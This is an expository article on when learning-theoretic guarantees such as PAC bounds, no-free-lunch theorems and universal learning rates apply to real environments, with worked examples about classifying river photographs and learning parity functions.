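# When do learning-theoretic feasibility guarantees transfer to real environments?

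## What does a learning guarantee promise?

Learning theory is the mathematical study of how much data and computation a machine needs to learn from examples. It has two main roots. Around 1970, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis worked out when a predictor's errors on a sample are a good guide to its errors in general. Leslie Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) added a limit on computation by requiring the learner to run in polynomial time, which means that its running time may grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

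Image classifiers and language models do learn, although some of the field's theorems look discouraging. The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a learner that does well on every problem, and results on computational hardness make it very likely that some problems would take any computer impractically long to solve. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) attributes the success of learning in practice to the large amount of structure that real-world problems share, which neural networks suit well. Whether this reconciles the theorems with practice depends on exactly what the theorems cover, and stating that requires a few definitions.

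### The parts of a learning problem

The first example is an image task from *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026). Conservationists fix an underwater camera at a narrow point in a coastal river, and it photographs whatever moves. They want a program that picks out the photographs of European seabass. For each picture they compute two numbers, the relative size of the main object and the average brightness, and they label a sample of pictures by hand. The second example is next-word prediction, in which a program reads the opening of a passage and guesses the word that follows. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the answers.

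The *environment* is the process that produces the data. Theorists model it as a probability distribution D over pairs of an input and a correct output. In the river, D determines how often large, bright objects pass the camera and how often such an object is a seabass. For text, it determines which openings occur and which words follow them. For an agent, such as a robot, the environment is a process that responds to the agent's actions. A *learner* is any procedure that takes data and returns a predictor or, for an agent, a policy. The *hypothesis class* H is the set of predictors that the learner chooses from or is compared against. For the seabass, it might contain every predictor that divides the square of size and brightness values with a straight line and labels one side "seabass". For text, it might contain every parameter setting of one neural network.

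Many predictors can fit the same sample yet give different predictions outside it, so the data alone cannot determine which one a learner should return. *Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer some of these predictors to others. Its most visible source is the choice of the class H, since a learner restricted to straight lines will never return a circle. In deep learning, H is usually so rich that it excludes little. Sterkenburg points out that simplicity then tends to come in later, through regularisation, which gives up some fit to the data for a simpler predictor.

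The standard theory connects the sample to the environment by assuming that the examples are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.), meaning that each comes from the same D and none affects any other. This assumption also covers the examples that the predictor will meet in use.

### The guarantee and the order of its quantifiers

Write L(h) for the true error of a predictor h, the probability that it gets a fresh example from D wrong. The central guarantee of the theory is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. A class H is PAC learnable if there are a learner A and a sample-size function m(ε, δ) such that

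- for every ε and δ between 0 and 1,
- for every distribution D on which some member of H makes no errors,
- with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m(ε, δ) or more i.i.d. examples from D,
- the predictor that A returns has true error at most ε.

Servedio (2025) explains in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* why both tolerances are unavoidable. A finite sample may contain none of the rare cases, so the guarantee must allow some error ε. The tolerance δ allows for the chance that the sample is very unrepresentative.

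The definition fixes the function m before the distribution D, so the same number of examples has to be enough in every environment, including the hardest. Such a guarantee is *distribution-free*. If the number of examples may depend on D, the guarantee is weaker and is called *distribution-dependent*. The learner still succeeds eventually in each environment, but someone who does not know D cannot work out beforehand how many examples that will take. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, cites work by Olivier Bousquet and colleagues, who developed a theory of distribution-dependent guarantees because they considered the distribution-free definition too pessimistic to explain practical machine learning.

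PAC learning in this form requires a flawless predictor somewhere in H. For next words that is hopeless. After "she poured herself a cup of" the next word may be "tea" or "coffee", and no predictor can be right every time. The *agnostic* version of the guarantee drops the requirement and compares the learner with the best member of its class instead. For every D whatsoever, with probability at least 1 − δ,

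L(A(S)) ≤ min L(h) + ε,

where S is the sample, A(S) is the predictor that the learner returns, and the minimum runs over all h in H.

This is more realistic, but the guarantee is weaker. If the best straight line misclassifies 30% of the river photographs, a learner that misclassifies 31% has met the agnostic guarantee with ε = 0.01. The theorem bounds how much worse the learner does than the best hypothesis in H, but not how well that hypothesis does, which depends on the environment. Sterkenburg calls the resulting justification "model-relative", meaning that it is a reason to trust the learner's choice within H, given that one already has some reason to believe in H.

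### How many examples?

For a finite class the sample size takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose that some member of H fits everything the environment can produce, and let the learner return any member that makes no mistakes on the sample. Call a predictor bad if its true error exceeds ε. A bad predictor gets each fresh example right with probability less than 1 − ε, so it survives m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are no more than |H| bad predictors. The probability that at least one of them survives is therefore at most |H| · e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no larger than δ and solving for m gives

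m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The result is distribution-free because the distribution D no longer appears in it. It still requires independence, because the proof multiplies the m probabilities together.

A straight line across the seabass square takes three numbers to specify. At 32 bits each, a computer can represent at most 2^96 such lines. If we round up to |H| = 2^100 and set ε = δ = 0.01, then ln|H| is about 69.3 and ln(1/δ) about 4.6, so the formula gives roughly 7,400 labelled pictures. Raising the confidence by lowering δ to one in a million increases that number only to about 8,300, but halving the allowed error ε doubles the sample.

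The bits in this calculation measure *description length*, the number of bits needed to write down an object in a fixed code. A class whose members all fit into b bits has at most 2^b members, so the sample size grows linearly with b, and each additional bit adds about 69 examples at ε = 0.01. A neural network with a billion 32-bit parameters takes 32 billion bits to write down. The formula gives about 2.2 trillion examples for the class of all such networks, or about 2,200 per parameter.

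If the class contains no flawless predictor, the number of pictures required rises again. The standard agnostic calculation for a finite class has ε² in the denominator and gives about 1.5 million pictures for the 2^100 lines. Infinite classes need a measure of size other than ln|H|, usually the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible labelling.

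The derivation does not depend on which predictors are in the class. Sterkenburg quotes a 1978 remark by Judea Pearl that the results stay the same if the simple hypotheses in a class are replaced by an arbitrary collection of the same size. The formula therefore gives 7,400 pictures for both 2^100 straight lines and 2^100 arbitrary rules. The number of pictures actually needed can differ because, as Pearl adds, it depends more precisely on the number of ways the class can label a sample. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of only 3, while that of 2^100 arbitrary rules can be as high as 100. Neither the size of a class nor its VC dimension settles whether it contains a good predictor for this river, which depends on the environment.

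### Enough data and enough computation

Any line consistent with all 7,400 pictures will probably predict well, but the learner still has to find one. *Statistical feasibility* means that a reasonable number of examples determines a good predictor. *Computational feasibility* means that a learner can find one in reasonable time. Efficient methods exist for straight lines. For 2^100 predictors with no structure to exploit, a machine that checked a billion every second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

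Servedio gives a clear example of a class that is feasible in both respects. Each object is described by n yes-or-no attributes, and the correct rule is a conjunction, such as "red and metal and not round". The learner starts with a rule that requires every attribute and also its opposite, then deletes the requirements that each positive example violates. The remaining rule fits the sample, and the running time is polynomial in n. Because there are only 3^n conjunctions, a polynomial number of examples is enough. The same counting argument shows that a polynomial number is also enough for the very rich class of all Boolean circuits of polynomial size. But the argument assumes that the learner can find a circuit that fits the examples, and finding a consistent member of a prescribed class is often computationally hard.

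Definitions of learnability differ on whether they limit computation time. *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* defines learnability with a time limit that is polynomial in 1/ε and in the size of the concept to learn. Sterkenburg's definition leaves computation aside. A reader who sees a class called "learnable" therefore has to check which definition is meant.

### Guarantees and impossibility results

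A positive guarantee has the form "there is a learner that succeeds in every environment". Its negation is that every learner fails in some environment, which may be different for each learner. The hard environment may also change with the sample size, as Sutherland (2024) points out in *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch*, course notes from the University of British Columbia. A class can therefore fail to be PAC learnable even if there is no single distribution on which a given learner keeps failing however large the sample gets.

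The two kinds of theorem therefore apply differently to a particular environment. A distribution-free guarantee holds for the river if its assumptions are true there, though the bound may be far too high. An impossibility result for the same class shows that a bad environment exists somewhere, but the proof usually does not establish whether the river is one. Impossibility results are still useful for theory because, as Sutherland notes, without them nobody could tell whether a large upper bound reflected a hard problem or a clumsy proof.

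### Four ways for a correct theorem to be uninformative

A guarantee *transfers* to an environment when its assumptions are true there and its conclusion is informative there. A mathematically correct guarantee can still fail to transfer.

The simplest case is a false assumption. Photographs taken seconds apart may show the same fish, and neighbouring words in a novel depend on one another, so neither sample is strictly i.i.d. Sterkenburg cites Peter Grünwald, who thinks the i.i.d. assumption may be quite realistic in some situations, and Glenn Shafer, who is more sceptical. Even where the assumption is reasonable during training, conditions can change afterwards. Servedio gives the example of an animal that has learned which plants to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. This is called *distribution shift*, and a PAC guarantee for the savannah does not apply to the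 forest.

The bound may also be *vacuous*, meaning true but uninformative. For the same billion-parameter network trained on a billion examples, solving the finite-class formula for ε gives an error rate of at most about 2,200%. The figure drops below 100% only with more than 22 billion examples. Modern networks are often in this situation, with more parameters than training examples, and still predict well on new data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes bounds from parameter counting as often vacuous for such networks, and *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) says the same of bounds that cover every possible setting of the parameters. The mathematics still applies to neural networks. The blog post *VC Theory Overview* points out that for some labelling rule and some distribution, a network does need an enormous amount of data, and the bound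 is accurate for that case but far too high for ordinary ones.

Sometimes the formal error function in the theorem doesn't match the practical goal. Suppose that 1% of the river photographs show a seabass. A program that always answers "no seabass" has a true error of 1%, which satisfies ε = 0.01, but it will never count a fish. Sterkenburg lists this mismatch among the reasons for caution, along with a subtler problem about δ. Strictly speaking, 1 − δ is the probability, before a sample is drawn, that the procedure will produce a good predictor. It is easily misread as the probability that the particular predictor now running on the camera is good.

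Finally, people misread a claim about all environments in a family as a claim about one of them. Even if no learner succeeds in every environment of the family, a learner may still succeed in a particular one. *VC Theory Overview* gives the example of a distribution that puts all its weight on a single input, where one labelled example is enough for perfect prediction, whatever the VC dimension of the class. A real environment need not be typical of its family; in Sutherland's words, "the world is not uniformly random". This is easy to miss when the family is described in familiar terms, such as all ways of labelling images, because the images that people actually photograph then seem like typical members.

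## Can a strong guarantee hold in every environment?

A PAC guarantee must hold for every distribution on which some hypothesis in the class makes no errors. A richer class includes more of these distributions, and once it is rich enough, no learner can meet the guarantee with the data it has. The no-free-lunch theorems make this precise, and a case with four inputs is small enough to check by hand.

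### No free lunch with four inputs

Suppose the river program records only whether the main object is large or small and whether the picture is bright or dark. Then there are four kinds of picture, and 2^4 = 16 ways to label them "seabass" or "other". Assume the four kinds are equally common and each of the 16 labellings is equally likely to be correct. The learner receives the correct labels for the two kinds with a large object and must label all four. Its error is the fraction of the four that it gets wrong.

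A learner that fits its sample makes no mistakes on the large kinds. Whatever labels the large kinds have, exactly four of the 16 labellings agree with them, one for each way of labelling the two small kinds. If the learner predicts "seabass" for both small kinds, its error in these four cases is as follows.

| Correct label, small and bright | Correct label, small and dark | Error |
|---|---|---|
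| seabass | seabass | 0 |
| seabass | other | 1/4 |
| other | seabass | 1/4 |
| other | other | 1/2 |

The average error is 1/4. Different predictions for the small kinds would move these errors to different rows, so every learner that fits its sample has an expected error of 1/4. A learner that gives each small kind the label of the large kind with the same brightness does as well on average as one that gives it the opposite label.

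If the learner's expected error averages 1/4 over all labellings, it must be at least 1/4 for some labelling. This removes the assumption that the labellings are equally likely, and Sutherland uses it to prove the PAC version of the theorem. If a class H has VC dimension at least twice the number m of examples, then for every learner there is a distribution D, on which some member of H makes no errors, such that the learner's error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. To derive these fractions from the 1/4, let p be the probability that the error exceeds 1/8. Since no error is larger than 1, the expected error is at most p + (1 − p)/8, so it can be 1/4 or more only if p is at least 1/7.

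A learner that returns the correct labelling for the hard distribution D, whatever the sample contains, makes no errors on D. The theorem therefore shows that each learner fails in some environment where another learner succeeds.

### What uniform averaging assumes

David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published the original no-free-lunch theorems in the 1990s. They counted only the errors on inputs outside the sample, which average 1/2 in the four-input case, and they averaged over all possible environments with equal weight. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average, even cross-validation, the standard practice of comparing several methods on data held back from training and keeping the best. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) describes two scientists who choose from the same set of favourite algorithms, one by cross-validation and the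 other by a different rule. The theorems give no a priori reason to prefer the first scientist's choice.

The conclusion depends on weighting all labellings equally. Under a uniform distribution over labellings, the label of an unseen input is independent of all the labels in the sample. Even with correct labels for 999,999 of a million kinds of picture, a learner could do no better than chance on the last one. All learners therefore perform equally badly on unseen inputs. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, therefore regard uniform averaging as an assumption that learning is impossible.

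Wolpert anticipated part of this criticism. He claimed only that nobody can prove one algorithm better than another without assumptions about the environment, not that all algorithms do equally well in practice. He argued that anyone who rejects the uniform distribution must justify a different one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he must also justify choosing the uniform distribution, and they doubt that a probability distribution over environments has any clear meaning. They keep a weaker statement that needs no averaging over environments: no procedure that maps data alone to predictions does well in every environment where some such procedure does well.

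This weaker statement concerns procedures whose only input is data. Many standard methods have a second input. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the method of returning the member of a class with the fewest errors on the sample, is undefined until somebody supplies the class. For a finite class F and n i.i.d. examples, Sterkenburg and Grünwald give the guarantee

expected error of ERM ≤ lowest error in F + √(ln|F| / 2n),

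which holds for every distribution. With the 2^100 straight lines and 7,400 pictures, the last term is about 0.07. The same calculation shows that "anti-ERM", which returns the member with the most errors on the sample, approaches the worst predictor in F. For cross-validation among k methods, half of the data for training and half for comparison, the corresponding term is √(ln k / n). A thousand methods and 10,000 examples give less than 0.03. So there is a provable reason to prefer ERM to anti-ERM and cross-validation to its opposite, relative to the class or the list of methods that the user has chosen.

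The four-input case shows how such a guarantee can be consistent with the no-free-lunch theorem. If F contains all 16 labellings and the learner has two examples, the term √(ln 16 / 4) is about 0.83. The guarantee is true, but it is loose enough to easily allow an average error of 1/4. To make it informative, the user has to collect more data or leave most labellings out of F, which helps only if F still contains a good one.

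Sterkenburg and Grünwald connect this to David Hume's problem of induction, the question of what justifies inferences from past cases to new ones. Hume thought every such inference rests on one principle, the uniformity of nature. The philosopher Elliott Sober replied that this confuses quantifiers, because each inference requires some assumption, but they need not all require the same one. In machine learning, the assumption is the class supplied for the task, and nobody has to show that the universe as a whole favours learning.

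This is a good answer to the claim that all algorithms are equivalent, but, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge, it doesn't explain why F should contain a good predictor for the river. They also see a particular difficulty in deep learning, where the class excludes little and the method is hard to separate from the model.

### The upper envelope of many learning curves

A *learning curve* shows a learner's expected error in one environment as the number of examples n grows. Distribution-free theorems describe such curves only indirectly. Suppose a share p of the river pictures is taken against the light, and all of these need the same label. The learner mislabels them until it has seen one, and it makes no other mistakes. The chance of seeing none in n examples is (1 − p)^n, so the expected error is p(1 − p)^n.

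For any fixed p, the error falls exponentially with the number of pictures, n. With p = 1%, it is about 0.37% after 100 pictures and about 0.00004% after 1,000. But a distribution-free bound must hold for every p. The worst p for a given n is 1/(n + 1), where the error is roughly 0.37/n. At 1,000 pictures that is about 0.037%, roughly 850 times the error in the river with p = 1%. Because the worst p changes with n, no single river has a learning curve that falls as slowly as 1/n.

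Sutherland's lower bound for larger samples has the same structure. For a class of VC dimension d and a sample of m > d/2 examples, the proof puts most of the probability on one input and spreads a total of (d − 1)/(4m) over the others. With probability above 1/100, the learner's error then exceeds (d − 1)/(32m). Doubling m halves the weight of the rare inputs, so the proof uses a different distribution at each sample size. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) describes the PAC rate as the upper envelope of the learning curves of all distributions. Observing this rate in an experiment would require measuring the error on many data sources and keeping only the worst result at each sample size. Practitioners usually collect more data from the same source instead.

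### Three possible rates

Bousquet and colleagues changed the order of the quantifiers. They call a class *universally learnable at rate R* if there is one learner such that, for every distribution on which the class can get arbitrarily close to zero error, there are constants C and c with

expected error after n examples ≤ C · R(cn) for all n.

The same learner must still work in every environment, but C and c may now depend on the environment. The paper proves that, for every class of at least three predictors, the best possible rate must be exponential (e^(−n)), linear (1/n) or arbitrarily slow.

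Finite classes have exponential rates. In a given environment, let ε be the smallest nonzero error among the members of H. By the counting argument of section 1, the probability that some member with nonzero error fits all n examples is at most |H|(1 − ε)^n. The environment determines ε here, whereas the user chose it in section 1.

For example, the class of all cut-offs on the real line, where each predictor labels every number at or above its cut-off "yes" and the rest "no", is learned at a linear rate. After n random labelled numbers, the gap between the largest "no" and the smallest "yes" is typically of order 1/n, and the data do not determine where in the gap the cut-off lies. If only whole numbers occur, the rate becomes exponential, because the learner stops making mistakes once it has seen the largest "no" and the smallest "yes" that can occur.

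The third case includes the class of all measurable predictors. Some learners have error that goes to zero in every environment of this class, but none has a guaranteed rate. For any learner and any rate, however slow, some fixed environment keeps the error above that rate at infinitely many sample sizes. This is a no-free-lunch theorem that holds even when the environment stays the same as the data grow.

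The three cases differ in which questioning plans H allows. A basic plan asks for the label of one input at a time, where each question may depend on the earlier answers and every sequence of answers fits some predictor in H. The rate is exponential exactly when no such plan can go on for ever. On the real line, a plan can go on for ever by repeatedly halving the interval that contains the cut-off. On the positive whole numbers, a single "yes" leaves only finitely many cut-offs, so the plan ends. Arbitrarily slow rates occur exactly when H allows an endless plan that asks about one input, then two at once, then three, and so on, with every combination of answers still possible.

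A class that is not PAC learnable can still be learned quickly in every environment. Bousquet and colleagues divide the inputs into separate blocks of size 1, 2, 3 and so on, and consider all predictors that answer "yes" only inside a single block. The blocks have no largest size, so the class has infinite VC dimension and is not PAC learnable. But one "yes" label identifies the block and leaves finitely many predictors, and the class is universally learnable at an exponential rate.

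The guarantee depends on the distribution, so the user does not know its constants beforehand. In the river with backlit pictures, c is close to p, and somebody who has never seen such a picture cannot tell whether p is zero or one in ten thousand. The 2020 results also require environments where the class can come arbitrarily close to zero error. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (2026) extends the framework to environments where the class cannot.

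Part of the missing information is recoverable. Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Distribution-Dependent Learning Curves*, split the curve into a part that depends on the environment and a part that does not. They define a new measure of a class, the VCL dimension d, which is never larger than the VC dimension. If d is finite, there is a learner whose expected error in every environment is at most

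(a constant) · d/n + C · e^(−cn),

where only C and c depend on the environment. The exponential term soon becomes negligible, and what remains is the same for all environments. The paper also proves a matching lower bound: for every learner, one fixed distribution keeps the error above a smaller constant times d/n at infinitely many sample sizes. If d is zero, the linear term disappears and every learning curve can fall exponentially. The environment thus decides how long the first phase lasts, and the class alone limits the guaranteed rate afterwards. But "soon" is relative to c, so a user with a fixed budget still cannot tell which phase the learner is in.

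### Can a bound be tight everywhere?

Another hope is to compute a bound after training, from the sample and the trained predictor. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) shows that when the model is overparameterised, no such bound can be *uniformly tight*, meaning close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every distribution. Informally, "overparameterised" means that the network has far more parameters than there are training examples. The paper's formal definition is that no learner succeeds across the whole collection of distributions under consideration, so it already assumes the kind of failure that the no-free-lunch theorem proves.

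In the four-input case, suppose the sample labels the two large kinds and the trained predictor is h. In one situation, h is the correct labelling and the algorithm returns h for every sample, so the true error is 0. In the other, the algorithm picked h from the four labellings that fit the sample, any of which may be correct, so the average error is 1/4. A number computed only from h and the sample is the same in both situations, so it cannot lie within 1/8 of both 0 and 1/4.

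With more inputs, the error in the second situation is almost always close to its average. Gastpar and colleagues prove that when a class has large VC dimension d and there are at most d/2 examples, every estimate of this kind is off by about 1/8 or more for a substantial share of combinations of algorithm and distribution. They take a broad view of which published bounds this covers, and include several based on the size of a network's weights.

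A bound might do better if it could also use a full description of the learning algorithm. For the constant algorithm, the error rate on the sample is an excellent estimate of the true error. But Gastpar and colleagues show that this advantage disappears for algorithms that learn something. Suppose that an algorithm does well in one group of environments, and that a second group produces samples that look much the same. Given such a sample, the algorithm returns a predictor suited to the first group. The predictor is wrong if the sample came from the second group, and one cannot tell from a description of the algorithm which group it came from. In one example with 11 possible labels, every estimate is off by about 0.45 with a probability of more than 0.4, so tossing a coin between the two possible error values would do almost as well.

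To avoid this limitation, Gastpar and colleagues recommend that every bound for overparameterised models either specify the distributions for which it is meant to be tight or rest on an explicit assumption about the algorithm that rules out the kind of learning just described. They concede that people may reasonably dispute how far the result applies to published bounds, or whether uniform tightness matters at all, since one can often check whether a bound is tight for a particular trained network.

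This concession is important because the theorem does not rule out the most common method of estimating error, testing on a sample held back from training, which is reliable in any i.i.d. environment. Gastpar and colleagues set this method aside because it measures the error afterwards without explaining why the learner succeeded. In their illustration, they take a small collection of natural images, use half of it for training, and show that no estimate is reliable if the relation between images and labels is arbitrary. Most of these labellings are unnatural, because real labels depend on what the pictures show. A bound that used this fact would make the kind of assumption about the distribution that they recommend.

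### A guarantee for almost every network

A theorem from May 2026 seems to point the other way. Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure*, prove that practically every standard network without recurrence has finite sample complexity in the agnostic PAC sense. In a feedforward network, the computation runs from input to output without loops. For any such architecture of fixed size there is a number K such that, with

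N ≥ C · (K + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

examples, the error rates on the sample and in the environment differ by at most ε for all parameter settings at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. The constant C is universal and K depends on the architecture, but neither depends on the data distribution or on how large the parameters become. The result covers standard image networks, graph networks and transformers with a fixed sequence length, the architecture behind most language models.

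The condition in the title excludes functions that oscillate without limit. An *o-minimal structure* is a collection of sets and functions in which every definable set of real numbers consists of finitely many points and intervals. Addition, multiplication and the exponential function can all belong to one such structure, and together they are enough to build most layers of modern networks. A sine wave on the whole real line cannot belong to one, because it crosses zero infinitely often. If a network could raise the frequency of a sine wave without limit, a single parameter could produce every labelling of arbitrarily large sets of inputs. Definable networks of fixed size cannot do this, so their VC dimension is finite.

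Kratsios and colleagues state that their theorem gives no sharp value for K and no efficient way to find good parameters, and that it does not cover networks that grow with the data or recur for an unlimited number of steps. Like any agnostic guarantee, it does not ensure low error. For networks as computers store them, finiteness already followed from counting arguments like the one in section 1, which cover every finite class. The new theorem extends finiteness to real-valued parameters of any size, with one proof that covers many architectures.

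The new guarantee is also compatible with the impossibility result of Gastpar and colleagues. A fixed network has a finite VC dimension d. The impossibility result applies when there are at most d/2 examples, while the new guarantee becomes informative only when there are many more than d. Kratsios and colleagues conclude that finite sample complexity is too coarse to distinguish standard architectures, which should instead be compared on inductive bias, symmetry, scalability and optimisation.

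### Why one environment is too few

Guarantees for all environments are weak, but a guarantee for only the environment of interest is too easy to prove. Let f be the correct labelling in that environment. A learner that ignores its data and returns f has zero error after zero examples, so the claim that some learner succeeds there is true but not useful. Sutherland's example is an environment in which the right response to every input is "banana please". The correct labelling of seabass in one particular river is learnable in the same trivial sense, however complicated it is.

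By contrast, a claim about a named algorithm can be informative, for example that a certain nearest-neighbour method reaches 3% error on this river after 5,000 pictures. But that is a fact about one case, and a measurement could establish it as well as a proof could. It carries over to another river only if the two rivers are similar in some relevant way, and specifying that similarity means describing a family of environments.

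A learner needs data as soon as there are two possible environments that require different labels and it does not know which one it is in. A constant answer fails in at least one of them, so the learner needs enough examples to tell them apart. If the family of environments includes every labelling of the unseen inputs, however, the no-free-lunch theorem applies. An informative existence theorem therefore needs a limited family with several members, and much of its content lies in the choice of that family. Universal learning is nontrivial even though its constants depend on the environment, because the same learner has to work for the whole family.

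*Instance-optimal* learning is an attempt to keep a broad family and still benefit from an easy environment. The aim is one learner that does nearly as well in each environment as a specialist designed for it. The specialist is given only the *marginal*, the distribution of the inputs without their labels, because no learner could compete with a specialist that had the correct labels. For the river, it would be given the frequency of each combination of size and brightness, but the correct rule could still be any member of H. Malte Darnstädt and Hans Simon call a learner *smart* if it matches these specialists for all marginals without being given the marginal. They showed that smart learning is possible for most marginals, where a prior fixed in advance defines "most". With Balázs Szörényi, they later found a class and a family of marginals for which the specialists' error tends to zero,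 while for any ordinary learner and any sample size there is a case in which the learner does little better than guess.

*Relatively Smart* (Dughmi and Pour, 2026) attributes the failure to input distributions that are hard to tell apart. Suppose there are 10,000 inputs and a class in which all but 100 of them always share the same label. If the inputs are equally common, a learner that predicts the most frequent label in its sample has an expected error of about 2% after a single example. If the 100 exceptions are much more common than the rest, the same learner can do very badly. Telling these cases apart without labels takes on the order of 100 sampled inputs, the square root of 10,000, because smaller samples from a uniform distribution over 10,000 inputs rarely contain repeats. With fewer inputs, the learner may be doing well, but the unlabelled data can't confirm it.

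Dughmi and Pour therefore require the learner to compete only with error rates that can be certified from unlabelled data, by a calculation that on average never understates the specialist's error in any environment of the family. Under this weaker standard, a known method, the one-inclusion graph learner, succeeds for every class and every marginal. It minimizes the worst-case number of mistakes when each example in turn is left out and predicted from the others. If a specialist can certify an error with m examples, this learner achieves at most e ≈ 2.72 times that error, plus any chosen margin η, with about e·m²/η examples. For m = 100 and η = 0.01, that is 2.7 million examples. The paper also constructs a class for which no learner can do substantially better than this quadratic growth in m. Whether plain ERM can also succeed, with any finite increase in the sample, is an open question.

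The learner does adapt to the environment, but only to which inputs are common. It gains nothing when the correct rule is simple. The theorem covers two-label problems in which H contains a perfect predictor, and its guarantee concerns the number of examples, not computing time. Restricting the family of distributions does not always help. Dughmi and Pour construct families for which no learner meets even the lowered standard, and they show that a larger family can be easier than a smaller one inside it. This can happen because a certificate must be valid for every distribution in the family, so adding a distribution can invalidate some of the specialists' certificates and leave the learner with less to match.

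## If learning is intractable in the worst case, why are many real tasks learnable?

The results in section 2 cover how many examples a learner needs, but not how long it must run. Some rules appear to take impractically long to learn even from enough examples. Most of the evidence for this comes from cryptography, which relies on functions that are easy to compute with a secret key and hard to predict without it.

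### Codebreaking as a learning problem

*Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (Kearns and Valiant, 1994) illustrates the connection between cryptography and learning with an eavesdropper, Eve. Alice publishes a program for encoding messages to her and keeps the decoding key secret. Eve can run the program on any message she likes, and each coded message paired with its original gives her a labelled example of the decoding function. A learner that could predict this function from such examples would let Eve read Alice's mail. The function itself is simple enough that Alice's key gives her a small circuit to compute it.

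No efficient learner can predict a *pseudorandom function* noticeably better than guessing. Such a function has a short secret key, and no efficient test can distinguish its outputs from coin flips. *How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1983) shows how to build these functions from one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. Suppose an efficient learner sees examples of a pseudorandom function with yes-or-no outputs and then predicts the output for a new input. If the outputs were real coin flips, it would be right half the time. If it were right 51% of the time on the pseudorandom function, counting its correct predictions would efficiently distinguish the function from coin flips, which contradicts the definition.

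The difficulty is computation rather than a shortage of data. For a 128-bit key, the finite-class formula of section 1 shows that about 9,300 examples are enough for an error of 1% with 99% confidence, but a learner that searched for the key might have to try about 3.4 × 10^38 keys.

Kearns and Valiant looked for the simplest functions that are hard in this way. They proved that an efficient distribution-free learner for Boolean formulae, finite automata or constant-depth threshold circuits (a simplified kind of neural network) could break the RSA cryptosystem, even if it predicted only slightly better than chance. Their result holds even when the learner may return any predictor that a computer can evaluate efficiently, whereas some earlier hardness results applied only to learners that had to return a particular type of rule. For rules of the type "(A and B) or (C and D)", finding one that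 fits the examples is NP-hard, but an efficient learner exists if it may return a different kind of predictor.

All these results assume that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved. The assumption is still well supported, since researchers have tried for decades without finding an efficient way to factor large integers on an ordinary computer.

### Parity and the missing signal

Parity is a simpler function that shows where the difficulty comes from. The input is a string of n bits, and the label indicates whether the bits at a hidden subset of positions sum to an odd number. With 50 bits, there are 19,600 subsets of size 3 and about 1.3 × 10^14 subsets of size 25. Each example with random bits eliminates about half of the wrong candidates, so about 20 examples are usually enough to identify a subset of size 3, and about 55 are usually enough for one of size 25.

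If all the labels are correct, the computation is easy too. Each example is a linear equation modulo 2 whose unknowns record which positions belong to the subset, and Gaussian elimination solves the system. But elimination adds equations together, which compounds their errors. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the sum of 25 equations is correct only 50.2% of the time. For noisy labels, *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) notes that no known algorithm finds k hidden positions in time n^o(k) when k is small compared with n. The exponent in the running time of known algorithms therefore grows in proportion to k, as it does for a search through all the candidates.

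Methods that tolerate noise usually work with averages over many examples, and for parity these averages contain almost no information. Suppose the hidden subset is {1, 2, 3} and a learner guesses {1, 2}. The guess agrees with the label exactly when bit 3 is 0, which is half the time. A guess with 24 of 25 positions right also scores 50%, the same as a guess with none right, so the learner can't tell from the score whether it is close.

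Michael Kearns's *statistical query* model makes this precise. The learner never sees individual examples, but can request averages over the distribution, which it receives with limited precision τ. A counting argument in *From Approximation to Emergence* shows that the answer to one query can depend noticeably on the hidden subset for only about 1/τ² candidates. With τ = 0.1, that is 100 candidates per query, so a learner needs on the order of 200 queries to cover the subsets of size 3 and more than a trillion to cover those of size 25.

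Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, repeatedly changes the parameters in the direction that most reduces the average error. The gradient, which gives this direction, is itself an average over examples. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) proves that if the target is drawn at random from all 2^d parities on d bits, the gradient at any given parameter setting varies across parities with a variance of at most G²/2^d, where G measures how strongly the network's output responds to its parameters. At 30 bits this bound is about a billionth of G², so about a billion different tasks produce almost the same gradient, whatever the architecture. In the paper's experiment, a network with one hidden layer, wide enough to represent every parity, reached lower accuracy as d increased, and at around 30 bits it did no better than chance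 in any reasonable training time.

Small subsets turned out to be learnable. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained 15 kinds of network on strings of 10, 20 and 30 bits with hidden subsets of size 2, 3 and 4. They used *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. With a suitable learning rate, every kind reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 attempts. Some networks also learned subsets of size 3 among 50 bits. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a multiple of k, which is close to the statistical-query limit, although the growth became steeper for larger n. The error typically stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell suddenly. Barak and colleagues showed that the network made steady progress during the flat phase, even though this progress was not visible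 in the error.

The two experiments are consistent. A random subset of 30 positions usually has about 15 members, and there are 155 million subsets of size 15, compared with 27,405 of size 4.

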